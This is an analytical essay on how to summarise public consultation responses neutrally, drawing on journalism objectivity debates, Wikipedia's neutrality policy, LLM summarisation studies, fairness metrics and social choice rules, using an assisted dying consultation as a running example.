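In "Objectivity as Strategic Ritual" (1972), the sociologist Gaye Tuchman criticized the way newspaper reporters tried to show they were objective. They quoted conflicting claims, added supporting facts, put contested words in quotation marks and placed the most important information first. She argued that they did this largely to protect themselves from critics, libel suits and their own bosses. In one of her examples, a senator says that the United States has fallen behind the Soviet Union in a type of missile. A reporter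 who can't check this claim can print it next to someone else's denial. Both quotations are accurate, but the reader still doesn't know who is right.

Summarisers can use the same defences. If a summariser writes that ten people fear "pressure", the quotation marks protect the summariser from being accused of endorsing the fear, but they may also make readers doubt that the pressure is real.

The press critic Jay Rosen objects to journalists seeking trust by advertising that they have no view. In "The View from Nowhere" (2010), a title borrowed from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, he argues that they often do this by placing themselves halfway between two sides. The midpoint is also a position, and it moves whenever either side changes its view. Rosen would rather have journalists disclose their background and views and show their work, though such disclosures rarely tell readers how much someone's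 background has affected a summary.

The American radio programme *Marketplace* fired Lewis Raven Wallace, a transgender journalist, over a 2017 blog post called "Objectivity is dead, and I'm okay with it". In the post and a later book, *The View from Somewhere* (2019), Wallace argues that nobody can be neutral in a debate about their own humanity, and that editors have used the demand for neutrality against reporters from marginalised groups. A disabled official asked to summarise the assisted dying statements could be in a similar position. Excluding that official for having a stake in the question would leave the work to people who may be slower to notice when a summary garbles group D's point.

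### The defenders

Martin Baron, a former executive editor of the *Washington Post*, replied to such criticisms in a 2023 essay, "We want objective judges and doctors. Why not journalists too?" Some judges decide cases badly because of their opinions, but people don't usually conclude that judges should stop trying to be objective. Baron follows the writer Walter Lippmann, who argued in the 1920s that journalists need an objective method because they are biased. On this view, reporters who have investigated thoroughly should say plainly what they found, and objectivity does not require them to give two sides equal credit.

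A. G. Sulzberger, the publisher of the *New York Times*, prefers the word "independence". In "Journalism's Essential Value" (2023), he defends following the facts even when they are unwelcome to the reporter or readers. He accepts that news organisations have had blind spots and that more diverse newsrooms help correct them. But he thinks reporters who start out sure of the answer will miss things, whichever side they are on.

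The two camps are partly arguing about different things, since Rosen and Wallace mainly attack the stance and Baron and Sulzberger mainly defend the method. Rosen doesn't object to verification, and Baron doesn't want reporters to pretend they have no opinions. Tuchman's criticism is harder to answer. Baron's reporters could respond by finding out about the missiles, but reporting couldn't show whether group A or group C is right about the taking of life. In a dispute about values, reporters can use the method to establish who holds which view and what reasons they give. That is most of what a report has to do, but it doesn't settle whose views the reporter should ask for.

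### Which views count as sides

Daniel Hallin, who studies political communication, explained how journalists answer that question in *The "Uncensored War"* (1986), a book about American coverage of the Vietnam War. He divided the journalist's world into three spheres:

| Sphere | Contents | What journalists do |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Values they assume nearly everyone shares | State them without looking for an opposing view |
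| Legitimate controversy | Disputes between recognised parties, as in elections | Balance the sides and stay neutral |
| Deviance | Views that mainstream society rejects | Ignore, expose or condemn them |

The rule of balance applies only in the middle sphere, and that sphere's boundaries move. Hallin argued that coverage of the war became more critical largely because politicians had divided over it, which brought opposition to the war into legitimate controversy. A reporter could have faithfully balanced the recognised sides in 1965 and again in 1970, yet given readers a very different range of opinion each time. This partly supports Wallace's complaint, because the boundary often depends on what powerful people are already arguing about.

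All three spheres could appear in a consultation. None of the hundred contributors thinks it is acceptable to pressure people to die, so a summariser could treat opposition to such pressure as common ground. If another contributor wrote that some very old people have a duty to die to spare their families, many officials would drop the statement as offensive. But the philosopher John Hardwig defended a version of this view in a bioethics journal in 1997, and other philosophers answered him as they would answer any argument. A summariser who dropped the statement without saying so would be applying a boundary that readers couldn't see. If the summariser disclosed that one statement had been set aside, and explained why, readers could at least object.

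LLMs can also put a question in the wrong sphere. In February 2024 someone asked Google's Gemini who had harmed society more, Elon Musk by tweeting memes or Hitler. Free Systems recounts that Gemini answered that both were bad and that it was up to each individual to decide. Nearly everyone puts that comparison in the sphere of consensus, so treating it as an open controversy looked absurd rather than fair. Google quickly fixed the fault.

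### False balance

Journalists call it false balance when a report treats two sides similarly even though the evidence strongly favours one. The best-known study is "Balance as Bias" (2004) by Maxwell and Jules Boykoff. It examined how 636 articles about global warming, published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002, treated the question of whether humans were contributing to the warming.

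| Treatment | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Roughly equal attention to human and natural causes | 53% |
| Both views, with more emphasis on the human contribution | 35% |
| More emphasis on doubts about the human contribution | 6% |
| Only the human contribution | 6% |

Climate scientists agreed much more than the largest group of articles suggested. Reporters had followed a professional norm and left readers with a wrong idea of the science. In a later study, Maxwell Boykoff found that American newspapers had largely stopped doing this by 2005–2006.

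The criticism depends on evidence about who is right. Equal space misleads readers about global warming because measurements favour one answer. There are no comparable measurements for "taking life is wrong". Even if most moral philosophers rejected that view, a summariser who gave group C less room for that reason would be taking a side in the dispute rather than correcting an error.

The Boykoffs also criticised the balance in newspaper coverage of what to do about global warming. This part of their argument is less secure, because how much to spend now to prevent harm later depends on the science but also on how much people care about future generations and the poor. Two people who accept the same forecasts can disagree about that.

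Some of the lesson does apply to the assisted dying statements. Group D predicts that a law would lead to pressure on disabled and old people, and evidence from places that already have such a law could support or undermine that prediction. Adding the evidence would go beyond summarising, but an official who reads only the summary should know that the claim is partly factual. Equal space could also suggest that contributors are split 50 to 50 when the real split is 65 to 35. Giving the numbers prevents this without deciding who is right.

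From 1949, the Fairness Doctrine required American radio and television stations to cover controversial issues and include contrasting views on them. Part of the justification was that frequencies were limited, so the market might not give listeners access to every argument. Critics said stations avoided controversial subjects so that they would not have to give airtime to everyone with an opinion. The regulator repealed the rule in 1987, arguing partly that Americans by then had plenty of other sources.

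The economists Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa found in 1997 that news and talk programming on AM radio grew rapidly after the repeal of the Fairness Doctrine. This fits the critics' account that the doctrine had discouraged stations from covering controversial issues, but AM stations were also losing their music audience to FM and needed something else to broadcast. A summariser who has to balance every dispute could similarly avoid disputes by writing mainly about what contributors agree on.

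### Wikipedia's rulebook

Wikipedia's unpaid editors work under a long neutral point of view policy. An early version condensed neutrality into one instruction, to assert facts, including facts about opinions, but not to assert the opinions themselves. The current rules fall roughly under attribution, due weight and impartial tone.

Under the attribution rule, an editor may write that a named person or group believes taking life is wrong, but may not state the belief as fact. This applies even to values in Hallin's sphere of consensus, so editors should not state that genocide is evil, only that someone has described it that way. Editors should also not present a seriously contested claim as a fact, or an uncontested fact as somebody's opinion. They should avoid vague attributions such as "many people think" because readers will ask who and how many. A summariser of the assisted dying statements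 can easily follow these rules, because the source always shows who holds each view and how many do.

Wikipedia's "due weight" rule asks editors to cover each view in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources, not its popularity among editors or the public. Views held by tiny minorities usually get no space, which is why the article on the Earth doesn't discuss modern belief in a flat Earth. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, offered the rule of thumb that a minority is significant if it is easy to name prominent people who belong to it. Editors also have to watch the order of material, the amount of detail and the choice of pictures, since each can give a view too much weight.

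This rule is difficult to apply to a consultation, where the statements being summarised are the sources. If an official ranked the views by what experts had published, group B might gain a lot of space, because palliative care has a large professional literature. But the government could have read that literature without consulting the public. If the official instead ranked views by prevalence, the five people in group B might be left out as a tiny minority. Wikipedia's editors exclude such views mostly to keep out claims with little evidence, but a consultation is partly a search for points that officials have not considered, and only one person may have thought of a particular point.

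To keep an impartial tone, Wikipedia editors avoid words that imply doubt, such as "claim", and paraphrase heated disputes instead of quoting the participants. Paraphrasing keeps insults out, but it can also weaken a moral judgement such as "taking life is wrong". Wikipedia's neutrality policy also discourages putting critics in a separate section, because readers tend to take the main text as settled and the criticism as mere objection.

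These written rules have still been hard to apply. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2024) cites research which found that editors rewrote the 39 distinct facts in Wikipedia's article on clean coal technology 142 times over three years. It also cites an estimate that 40% of all edits go to coordination between editors, such as reaching consensus. A 2019 study of American editors found that groups with a mix of political views tended to produce better articles than like-minded groups, perhaps because each side made the other find better sources. However, people chose which articles to work on, so the mix may not have caused the difference.

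Interpretations of the rules also change. The political scientist Sverrir Steinsson traced how Wikipedia became firmer in rejecting pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. He attributed this to changing interpretations of an ambiguous policy and to the departure of editors who had lost earlier disputes. Most people who want accurate articles would welcome the result, but the change also shows that a written neutrality rule only partly determines how summaries will turn out.

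### Sanger's stricter reading

Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's other co-founder, drafted much of the original neutrality policy and thinks editors have abandoned it. Sanger (2015) defined neutral writing about a dispute as asserting none of the views, presenting each as sympathetically as possible and giving each an equitable amount of space. He calls objectivity a state of mind and neutrality a way of writing, so a writer with strong opinions can still produce a neutral text. His test is whether readers can tell which side the writer is on. After teaching a course on the philosophy of religion, he asked his students whether he believed in God. About a third said yes, a third said no and a third thought he was agnostic.

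A bad text can pass this test. If a summariser invented an equal number of arguments for each side, nobody could guess the summariser's opinion. Sanger also expects partisans to complain about neutral writing, and many do see even-handed coverage as hostile to their side. Complaints from both sides are therefore weak evidence that a text is neutral.

Sanger discusses how much space an article should give each side of a dispute, using measles vaccination as an example. He says about 9% of Americans considered it unsafe, and he sees a case for giving their view 9% of an article and a case for giving it half. For an article introducing a policy debate, he favours roughly equal space, because giving one side more would hint at the right answer and readers should decide for themselves. For reporting on scientific research, he accepts that most of the material will support the majority view. Likewise,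 he thinks science textbooks should follow the science on climate change, while articles about the politics should give the sides roughly equal space.

Sanger would also exclude some views. He would leave Holocaust denial out of a history textbook because very few people believe it. He concedes that neutrality is always relative to a community, so an American article that is fair to both sides on gun rights can look heavily biased to a British reader. His disagreement with Wikipedia is therefore mostly about who decides which views are significant. Wikipedia's editors look at reliable sources, while Sanger gives much more weight to what the public believes.

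In *Revive the original neutrality policy*, Sanger argues that Wikipedia editors have built a bias into the rules by first deciding which sources are reliable, because people with different worldviews trust different sources. He wants articles to never take sides on divisive political or religious topics, even if one side dominates universities and the mainstream media. His examples of bias include an article that described the God of the Bible in secular scholarly terms, and one that said, in Wikipedia's own voice, that Donald Trump had made many false and misleading statements.

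Evidence can often settle whether a politician has said something false, and supporters' disagreement does not by itself weaken that evidence. Attributing every such finding to opponents would make facts look like opinions. Sanger is more persuasive about values. Scholars may know more than other people about how assisted dying laws work in practice, but it is far from clear that they know better whether taking life is wrong. A summary that gave group C's view less respect because few academics shared it would be biased in roughly the way he describes.

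### The disputes of 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 Wales objected to the opening of Wikipedia's article "Gaza genocide", which said in Wikipedia's own voice that Israel was committing genocide. He was leading a working group on neutrality at the time, The Jewish Chronicle reported, and called the article "particularly egregious". He proposed an opening sentence saying that governments, NGOs and legal bodies had "described or rejected" Israel's actions as genocide. Gizmodo's *Wikipedia Article on Gaza Genocide Locked Over Alleged Bias* reported that editors had already been arguing about the article's neutrality and that it was locked before Wales commented.

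Wales has no special authority over other editors. *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?* (Wilmot, 2026) quotes one editor who told Wales to "show your homework" and called him "just an editor". Editors were angry partly because they had spent a lot of time weighing the evidence.

Both positions have a basis in the policy. Editors should attribute a seriously contested claim, as Wales wanted, but if the best sources largely agree, attribution would make a fact look like an opinion. The policy does not specify exactly how much disagreement makes a claim seriously contested. Wales's sentence leaves out how many bodies took each position and how much expertise they had, so it does better on attribution than on due weight. The article's title would have kept the disputed word regardless of how the first sentence was worded.

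The following June, editors banned Sanger indefinitely. He had drafted a project on "intellectual diversity" that aimed to change Wikipedia's rules on representing viewpoints, religions and parties. The stated reason was canvassing, which 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for ‘Canvassing’* explains as calling on followers elsewhere to influence Wikipedia's content. Bandler (2026), in *Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting ‘anti-bias initiative’*, reports that Sanger denies canvassing and called the process a "kangaroo court". Sanger (2026), in *I Co-Founded Wikipedia. Now I’m Banned for Life*, presents the ban as punishment for independent thinking.

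Britta Gustafson, an editor for 25 years, defends the ban in Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* (2026). She says that the draft project broke no rule, but that inviting only people who will take your side rigs a discussion meant to be open to all editors. She admits that many less popular articles have glaring gaps in neutrality, but thinks patient editors can fix them under the existing rules. She argues that when editors dispute how much weight a view deserves, the policy pushes them to look for better sources.

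The rule against canvassing can be sound even if Sanger is right about bias, because a discussion packed with one side's supporters would be a poor way to correct that bias. But open participation doesn't guarantee a balanced group of editors, and people who think the rules are unfair may leave. Public consultations like the Scottish one have both problems, and a fair summary of the answers can't make the respondents representative.

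### Language models as Wikipedia editors

Ashkinaze and colleagues tested whether LLMs could apply the policy's rules on wording. They took sentences that Wikipedia editors had flagged as biased, and the editors' rewrites, and asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral-Medium which were biased. The highest accuracy was 64%, where guessing would give 50%, and including the text of the policy in the instructions made no significant difference. The models tested are now several generations old.

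GPT-3.5 called 83% of sentences biased when given no examples and 59% when given ten, although only half were biased. Mistral-Medium made the opposite mistake and called too many sentences neutral. The models often judged sentences by their strongly worded adjectives and nouns. They flagged a sentence reporting that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite, even though the writer had attributed the insult correctly. A model that does this might also flag an accurate report that 25 contributors consider assisted dying wrong.

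GPT-4 was better at rewriting sentences that an editor had already flagged. It removed 79% of the words that editors had removed, but those made up only 37% of the words it removed. On average it changed about 14 words per sentence, not counting common ones like "the", while editors changed about four. In one case an editor had deleted only the word "unfortunately", and GPT-4 rewrote much of the rest of the sentence. In a consultation summary, each extra change could misrepresent what someone wrote.

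The researchers then showed pairs of rewrites to 147 Americans without saying who wrote each one. These readers judged GPT-4's version more neutral about 70% of the time. Its smoother grammar may have influenced them, since they also tended to find it more fluent. Still, the public might see a summary as fairer even if experienced editors would consider it over-edited.

GPT-4's edits were sometimes easier to defend than the editor's. One sentence said that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" certain conditions. The editor changed this to "treats", which sounds even more certain, while GPT-4 wrote "claims to treat" in one version and "provides services" in another. Ashkinaze and colleagues thought GPT-4 had arguably followed the policy more faithfully. But editors are supposed to use "claims" with care, and "says it treats" would have attributed the statement without suggesting that the clinic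 was wrong.

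## How much space should each view get?

Sanger saw a case for giving a view held by 9% of Americans 9% of an article, and also a case for giving it half. A summariser with 100 words for the hundred statements on assisted dying has the same choice.

The most familiar rule goes by prevalence, the share of contributors who hold a view, so each of the 100 people gets one word. Another rule gives equal space to every distinct view. A summariser can also take account of intensity, meaning how much a view matters to the people who hold it. Suppose the contributors rated this from 1 to 5, and the average was 3 in groups A and B, 4 in group C and 5 in group D. Each group's space then depends on its size multiplied by its rating:

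```
words for a group = 100 × (people × rating) / (total of people × rating for all groups)
```

The products are 180, 15, 100 and 50, which add up to 345. Group D therefore gets 100 × 50 / 345, or about 14 words.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Supporters (A and B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 60 | 5 | 25 | 10 | 65 |
| Equal space per view | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Equal space, with A split into two views | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
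| Prevalence times intensity (rounded) | 52 | 4 | 29 | 14 | 57 |

### Counting heads

The argument for allocating space by prevalence is that contributors are equals, so no one's opinion should take up more room than anyone else's. A summariser who departs from this rule has to explain why some people count for more. The rule also requires no judgement about whose reasons are good, and anyone who has the statements can check the result.

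Giving each view space in proportion to its support requires a decision about what to count. In 2023 the British government consulted the public on smoking and youth vaping, and 896 organisations replied. Officials judged the strength of each theme by counting how often it came up in those replies, according to the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024). That method counts a medical body with thousands of members once, the same as a single vape shop. Counting members instead would mean assuming that they all agree with the body.

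A count also describes only the people who answered, and in Scotland the short survey and the long form produced opposite majorities.

The length of a passage is also a poor way to show how many people hold a view. Group B's five words are enough for "Five want palliative care first" but not for any explanation. Group A has 60 words for a reason that takes about ten, so the summariser would have to pad. It seems better to give each reason the room it needs and state how many people hold it, since "sixty" shows the size of group A in one word. This works well when there are only four reasons, but a consultation with 50,000 responses may contain hundreds, and the summariser still needs a rule for which ones to include. Some readers will probably also assume that a longer passage describes a more important view, whatever numbers it gives.

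### Equal space for each view

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that if one of two opinions deserves special encouragement, it is whichever is in the minority, because people are more likely to neglect the interests it represents. The political theorists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer argue in "Discursive Representation" (2008) that a democracy should represent discourses, meaning shared ways of understanding an issue, as well as people, and that a discourse can deserve a hearing however few followers it has.

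Qualitative researchers often take a similar view of themes. Braun and Clarke wrote in 2006 that a theme's importance doesn't necessarily depend on how often it appears, and that analysts should ask whether it captures something important about the research question. An official looking for gaps in a bill will learn little from reading group A's reason for the sixtieth time.

Joseph Maxwell defended counting in "Using Numbers in Qualitative Research" (2010), partly because numbers make it harder for an analyst to select only the evidence that fits a favourite conclusion. An analyst can choose which points to discuss based on their importance and still report how many people raised each one.

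The main weakness of equal space is that someone must decide what counts as one view. Suppose an analyst divides group A's reason into a right to choose when to die and a right to choose how. There are now five views with 20 words each, and supporters' share of the summary rises from 50% to 60% even though nobody has changed their mind. An opponent could respond by dividing group C into religious and secular objections, which would bring the share back to 50%. Neither split would change supporters' share if space were allocated by prevalence, because splitting a group also splits its count.

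A single new contributor can also shift the balance. If a 101st person wrote that the law should cover anyone who is tired of life, and each view got equal space, that person would get 20 words and the 60 people in group A would be left with 20 to share.

### How strongly people feel

The political scientist Robert Dahl asked in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956) whether majority rule still makes sense when a minority cares much more than the majority does. The example is a mild case of this problem, since sixty people care moderately about having a choice, while the ten in group D feel strongly that the law would put vulnerable people under pressure. Weighting by intensity gives group D 14 words instead of 10.

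Dahl doubted that any constitutional rule could solve the problem. Nobody can directly observe how strongly someone else feels, and rules designed to protect minorities, such as equal votes for small states in the US Senate, protect them whether or not they feel strongly.

Asking people to rate their own feelings gives them a reason to exaggerate. If everyone answers 5, each group gets the same space as under prevalence. If only group C does this, its space rises from 29 words to 34. Even with honest ratings, the allocation depends on the scale. On a scale from 0 to 4, the same answers would be 2, 2, 3 and 4, and group D would get 16 words instead of 14. Organisers can discourage exaggeration by giving each person a fixed number of points to divide among several questions, but this helps less if most people care about only one of them.

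Strong feelings are also an imperfect guide to what is at stake. The patients most exposed to pressure may be too ill to answer a survey, and people sometimes feel strongly about a law that will never affect them.

### The better argument

Many deliberative democrats, who think political decisions should come from reasoned discussion, would say these rules all measure the wrong thing. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas wants citizens to be open to the "unforced force of the better argument". On one reading, this means the strongest reasons should get the most space in a summary. Group D might get a lot of space under this rule if the evidence supported its prediction.

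It is hard to say who should grade the arguments. The officials who wrote the bill have an interest in the result. A grader who rewards evidence would mark down moral principles such as "taking life is wrong", and one who likes fluent writing would favour educated contributors. In "Against Deliberation" (1997), the political scientist Lynn Sanders warned that people often judge an argument by who makes it and how, so some groups get less attention however good their reasons are.

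An LLM could grade thousands of arguments cheaply, but it may not grade them as people would. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* compared LLMs' ratings of summaries with ratings by members of the public. The correlations never exceeded 0.4, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The paper also cites a survey of research on LLM judges, which found that they tend to favour texts for their length, position or air of authority. An LLM might therefore grade a long statement that quotes a professor above a short one with a better point.

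Habermas's own account also gives the summariser a reason not to rank the arguments, because the better argument is supposed to prevail in a discussion among the people concerned. A summariser who ranks them beforehand does some of the judging for the contributors, who may never find out which reasons ranked too low to be included.

### Fairness measures

Computer scientists have turned some of these rules into tests. In *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (2019), Dash and colleagues tested whether programs that choose tweets for a summary gave different social groups equal or proportional shares. They also adapted a rule of thumb from American employment law, under which no group's selection rate should be less than 80% of the highest group's rate.

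In the assisted dying example, the selection rate would be the number of words per contributor. The prevalence rule passes the 80% test because every contributor gets one word. The intensity rule fails because each member of group A gets 60% as much space as each member of group D. Equal space fails by a much wider margin, since each member of group B gets five words and each member of group A gets less than half a word. The 80% test is a looser version of proportional fairness, so it can't help decide whether proportional or equal shares are fairer.

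Other measures ignore length and ask only whether a view appears. One is the OvertonScore, which Poole-Dayan and colleagues developed for answers by LLMs. Its name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes it as a measure of set coverage based on human judgements, which means roughly that it records how much of the range of people's views an answer includes. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that measuring coverage is not enough, and pairs it with a measure of validity:

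```
coverage = views in both the summary and the reference list / views in the reference list
validity = views in both the summary and the reference list / views in the summary
```

The reference list contains the views that people support or consider defensible. Suppose a summary reports the views of groups A, C and D and adds that doctors would resign, which nobody said. Its coverage is 3/4, because it leaves out group B, and its validity is also 3/4, because one of its four views is invented. If only coverage counted, an LLM could get a high score by listing every opinion it could think of. The paper also recommends merging paraphrases before counting, so that splitting group A's reason in two doesn't raise the score.

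Both 71-word summaries score perfectly on coverage and validity, so these measures don't distinguish them. Covering many views also seems to be different from sounding neutral. A cautious answer from the political centre can leave out much of what people think. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports that OvertonScore is moderately negatively correlated with political neutrality, so answers that covered more views tended to be less neutral.

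*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* points out that a summary's score depends on who proposed the views on the reference list, who judged them defensible and what happened when those judges disagreed. For example, if nobody listed the view that some very old people have a duty to die, a summary could leave it out without losing marks. The paper suggests using separate lists for different groups of people.

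### How large must a group be to earn a place?

Coverage treats a view with one supporter the same as a view with 60. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine people's preferences, has a condition that takes into account how many people support each view but still protects sizeable minorities. It applies when the summary is a list of contributors' own statements and people have said which statements they approve of.

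Suppose there are n people and the list has room for k statements. The list satisfies justified representation if, in every group of at least n/k people who all approve of the same statement, at least one person approves of something on the list.

In the assisted dying example, suppose that people approve only of statements that express their own group's view. For a list of four statements, n/k is 25, so groups A and C are each guaranteed a statement, but groups B and D are not. Group D is guaranteed one once the list has ten statements, and group B once it has 20. If people in groups B and D approved of each other's statements, they would form a group of 15, which is large enough to be guaranteed a statement on a list of seven. The condition therefore sets a definite minimum size for a minority to be guaranteed a statement, but that minimum falls as the summary gets longer.

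Justified representation still allows some lopsided lists. One statement from group A and three from group C would satisfy it, although group A has more than twice as many members as group C. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish et al., 2024) proposes a stricter version called balanced justified representation. It requires that each person can be assigned to one statement on the list, with people spread as evenly as possible across the statements. In any group of n/k people who all approve of a common statement, at least one member must be assigned a statement they approve of.

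With four statements, each must represent 25 people. A list with one statement from each group would fail the balanced test, because only 25 of group A's 60 members could be assigned their group's statement, and the other 35 would be assigned one they don't approve of. To pass, the list must contain at least two statements from group A and one from group C, and the remaining statement can come from any group. Balanced justified representation therefore requires something fairly close to proportional space, while the original condition allows equal space.

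Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, tested approximations of both conditions and their own variant, designed to avoid statements with similar voting patterns. They used online discussions among Americans about the right to protest, with 105 to 307 participants per question, and counted people as unrepresented if they approved of no statement on the list.

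On the two most divisive questions, choosing the statements with the most approvals did no better than choosing at random, and sometimes did worse. This can happen because the most popular statements may all appeal to the same people. In the assisted dying example, the three statements with the most approvals would all come from group A. The methods based on justified representation were strongest when the list was very short, and the new variant usually left the fewest people unrepresented when there were two or three statements. With somewhat longer lists, a method that spread its choices across the range of opinions sometimes did better than the two established conditions. Bridging, which favours statements that people from different political camps approve of, was a good compromise, but it requires information about contributors' politics.

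Each participant had voted on only a few statements, and a model estimated the missing votes. However, Hafid and colleagues found similar results in British data with complete votes, from groups of five people. In practice, the methods require people to vote on each other's statements, which many consultations don't ask them to do. The methods also only choose among existing statements, so they don't help with wording a summary or merging several views into one position.

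### DeliberationBank

LLMs usually write summaries without an explicit rule for how much weight to give each view, so researchers have to infer from the results how they treat small groups. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* introduces DeliberationBank, a dataset built with the help of 7,500 Americans. 3,000 of them wrote an opinion on one of ten questions, about subjects such as tipping, refugees and health insurance. Five LLMs then wrote 750 summaries of samples of these opinions.

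The other 4,500 participants, six per summary, each gave their own opinion and then rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected their perspective, how informative and balanced it was, and whether they would want policymakers to use it. They also compared it with another summary on the same question.

The researchers trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, to predict these judgements from a person's opinion and the text of a summary. Its predictions correlated with people's judgements at about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose LLM in the comparison. They then used it to score summaries by 18 LLMs. The average scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, which corresponds to about 3.4 to 4 points out of 5. The models' neutrality scores were within about 0.02 of one another. Summaries improved as the models were given more opinions, but only up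 to about 100. That is discouraging for consultations with thousands of responses, though the models date from 2025 or earlier.

People who believed they held a minority view got lower scores for representation, by up to 0.08 on the question about tariffs (about 0.6 of a point out of 5) and by about 0.02 on the question about AI. The researchers attribute the larger gap to the smaller number of minority opinions about tariffs.

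Whether such a gap is unfair depends partly on the rule for dividing space. If space goes by prevalence, rarer views get less of it, and the people who hold them are likely to feel less well represented. If every view should get equal space, the gap is more clearly a fault. Word counts for each view in the models' summaries would be useful, because a summary can represent group B badly either by giving its condition too few words or by misstating it.

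It also matters who counts as a minority. The study defined minorities by people's own beliefs about whether most Americans agreed with them, and these beliefs can be mistaken. Someone in group A might believe that most of the country opposes assisted dying, yet agree with 60 of the 100 contributors. A later version of the study also uses a second definition, and the two minorities overlap by less than 10%. A summariser who protected one might therefore do very little for the other.

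Another possible bias comes from the order in which LLMs read the opinions. The abstract of the study's earlier version says this order affects their summaries. The later version reports a test of two models that found no consistent effect, although its list of contributions still mentions order bias. The test is better evidence than the list, but two models are too few to show that order never matters.

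### Copies, campaigns and bots

All these rules are harder to apply when one person can send many responses. The British vaping consultation received 118,756 responses, and the health department concluded that bots had sent 90,835 of them. Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath, who studied the incident, call it the first documented case of large-scale automated interference in a public health consultation, according to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026).

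Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that 79.6% of respondents favoured restrictions on disposable vapes when bots were excluded. If the bots had been counted, 81.3% would have appeared to oppose the restrictions.

The department said the suspicious responses didn't fit the route a person would take through the form, and that many were copies sent in quick succession from a few internet addresses. The consultation had 71 questions, according to *The UK Tobacco and Vapes Bill (2023/4)*, but all but two of the suspicious responses answered only three. This is fairly strong evidence of automation, though Maani and Gilmore could not check the classification because the department refused to release the technical data. They also could not tell who sent the responses. Press reports described the bots as AI, but the study does not identify the technology.

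The bots ticked boxes but wrote no comments, so removing them would have flipped the headline percentage without changing a summary of people's reasons. Allocating space by prevalence is the rule most vulnerable to copies, because each copy adds weight. Under equal space, a million copies of one view still count as one view, so a manipulator would do better to have an LLM invent a hundred different reasons for the same conclusion.

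Campaigns involving real people are harder to deal with. A study of an Australian consultation about vaping found text from a tobacco and vaping industry campaign in 26% of the responses from individual vape users, as Davey (2023) reports in *quarter of submissions from vape users to australian inquiry parrot text*. In an earlier British consultation on plain cigarette packaging, 665,989 of the 668,433 responses came from campaigns, according to Bot Mutiny.

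People who send in a ready-made letter may believe it as sincerely as people who write their own. Discarding the letters would ignore these people, but counting every letter in full gives a lot of power to whoever has the longest mailing list. The 2,444 responses about cigarette packaging that weren't ready-made letters made up less than 0.4% of the total, so if space were allocated by prevalence, they would have got less than half a word in a 100-word summary.

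A summariser can avoid both extremes by describing the letter's argument once, stating how many people sent it, and reporting the individual responses separately. Readers can then decide how much weight to give the campaign. This depends on recognising the letters, which is getting harder. If a thousand people each ask an LLM to reword the same opinion, the results may look just like a thousand versions requested by one person. Identity checks would help, but Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos points out that every barrier against bots also makes it harder for real people to take part.

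In a British government consultation, 307 respondents disclosed links to the tobacco industry. The government summarised their views alongside everyone else's but did not consider them when deciding on policy, because an international treaty obliges it to protect health policy from the industry's interests. Including a view that has no weight in the decision is easier to defend than leaving it out, since readers can see what the government disregarded and why.

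## Should a summary give views in their strongest form?

The summariser still has to decide how well to put group C's case, however many words it gets. Some people who write to a consultation leave out steps in their reasoning, exaggerate, or insult the reader. A summariser can keep these faults, tidy them up, or replace the argument with a better one for the same conclusion.

### Charity and humanity

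Understanding another person requires some generosity. Philosophers call this the principle of charity, and W. V. Quine defended a version of it in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist translating a language that no outsider had ever learned. If the linguist's translations have people constantly saying obviously false things, such as that it is raining on a sunny day, the translations are probably bad. Quine thought the same applies between people who share a language. In a passage quoted in *A New Approach to Charity*, he describes a listener who stops taking a neighbour's words at face value because another reading makes the message less absurd.

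Donald Davidson went further and argued that interpretation is impossible without charity. To work out what people mean, an interpreter has to know roughly what they believe, but the main evidence for what they believe is what they say. Davidson's solution was for the interpreter to assume from the start that speakers are largely consistent and largely right about the world around them. Lander University lists these assumptions as his principles of coherence and correspondence.

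In 1973 Richard Grandy proposed the principle of humanity as a rival to Davidson's principle of charity. Under Grandy's principle, an interpreter attributes the beliefs that anyone might have in the speaker's position, including mistakes. Suppose a guest at a party sees a man drinking water from a martini glass and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." That man is not a philosopher, but the only guest who really has a martini is one, and he is out of sight in the garden. An interpreter who only wanted the speaker to be right would take the remark to be about the man in the garden. Grandy thought it was about the man in view, and that the speaker had made an understandable mistake. Davidson's defenders reply that his later versions of charity also allow for easily explained mistakes.

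The two principles can lead to different summaries. Suppose an opponent of assisted dying writes that every country where it is legal now allows it for children. Belgium does, but New Zealand's law covers only adults. A summariser who wanted the writer to be right would write "some countries allow it for children". One who followed Grandy's principle of humanity would guess that the writer had read about Belgium and generalised, and would report the claim as written. Humanity seems the better guide here, because officials need to know what people believe even when it is false.

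### Steelmanning

A straw man is a weak version of someone's view that is easy to attack. The writer Rob Bensinger defines the opposite, steelmanning, in *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche* as addressing the best form of an argument, even if the other person did not present that form. Charity is a way to find out what someone meant, whereas a steelman can be an argument nobody in the discussion has thought of.

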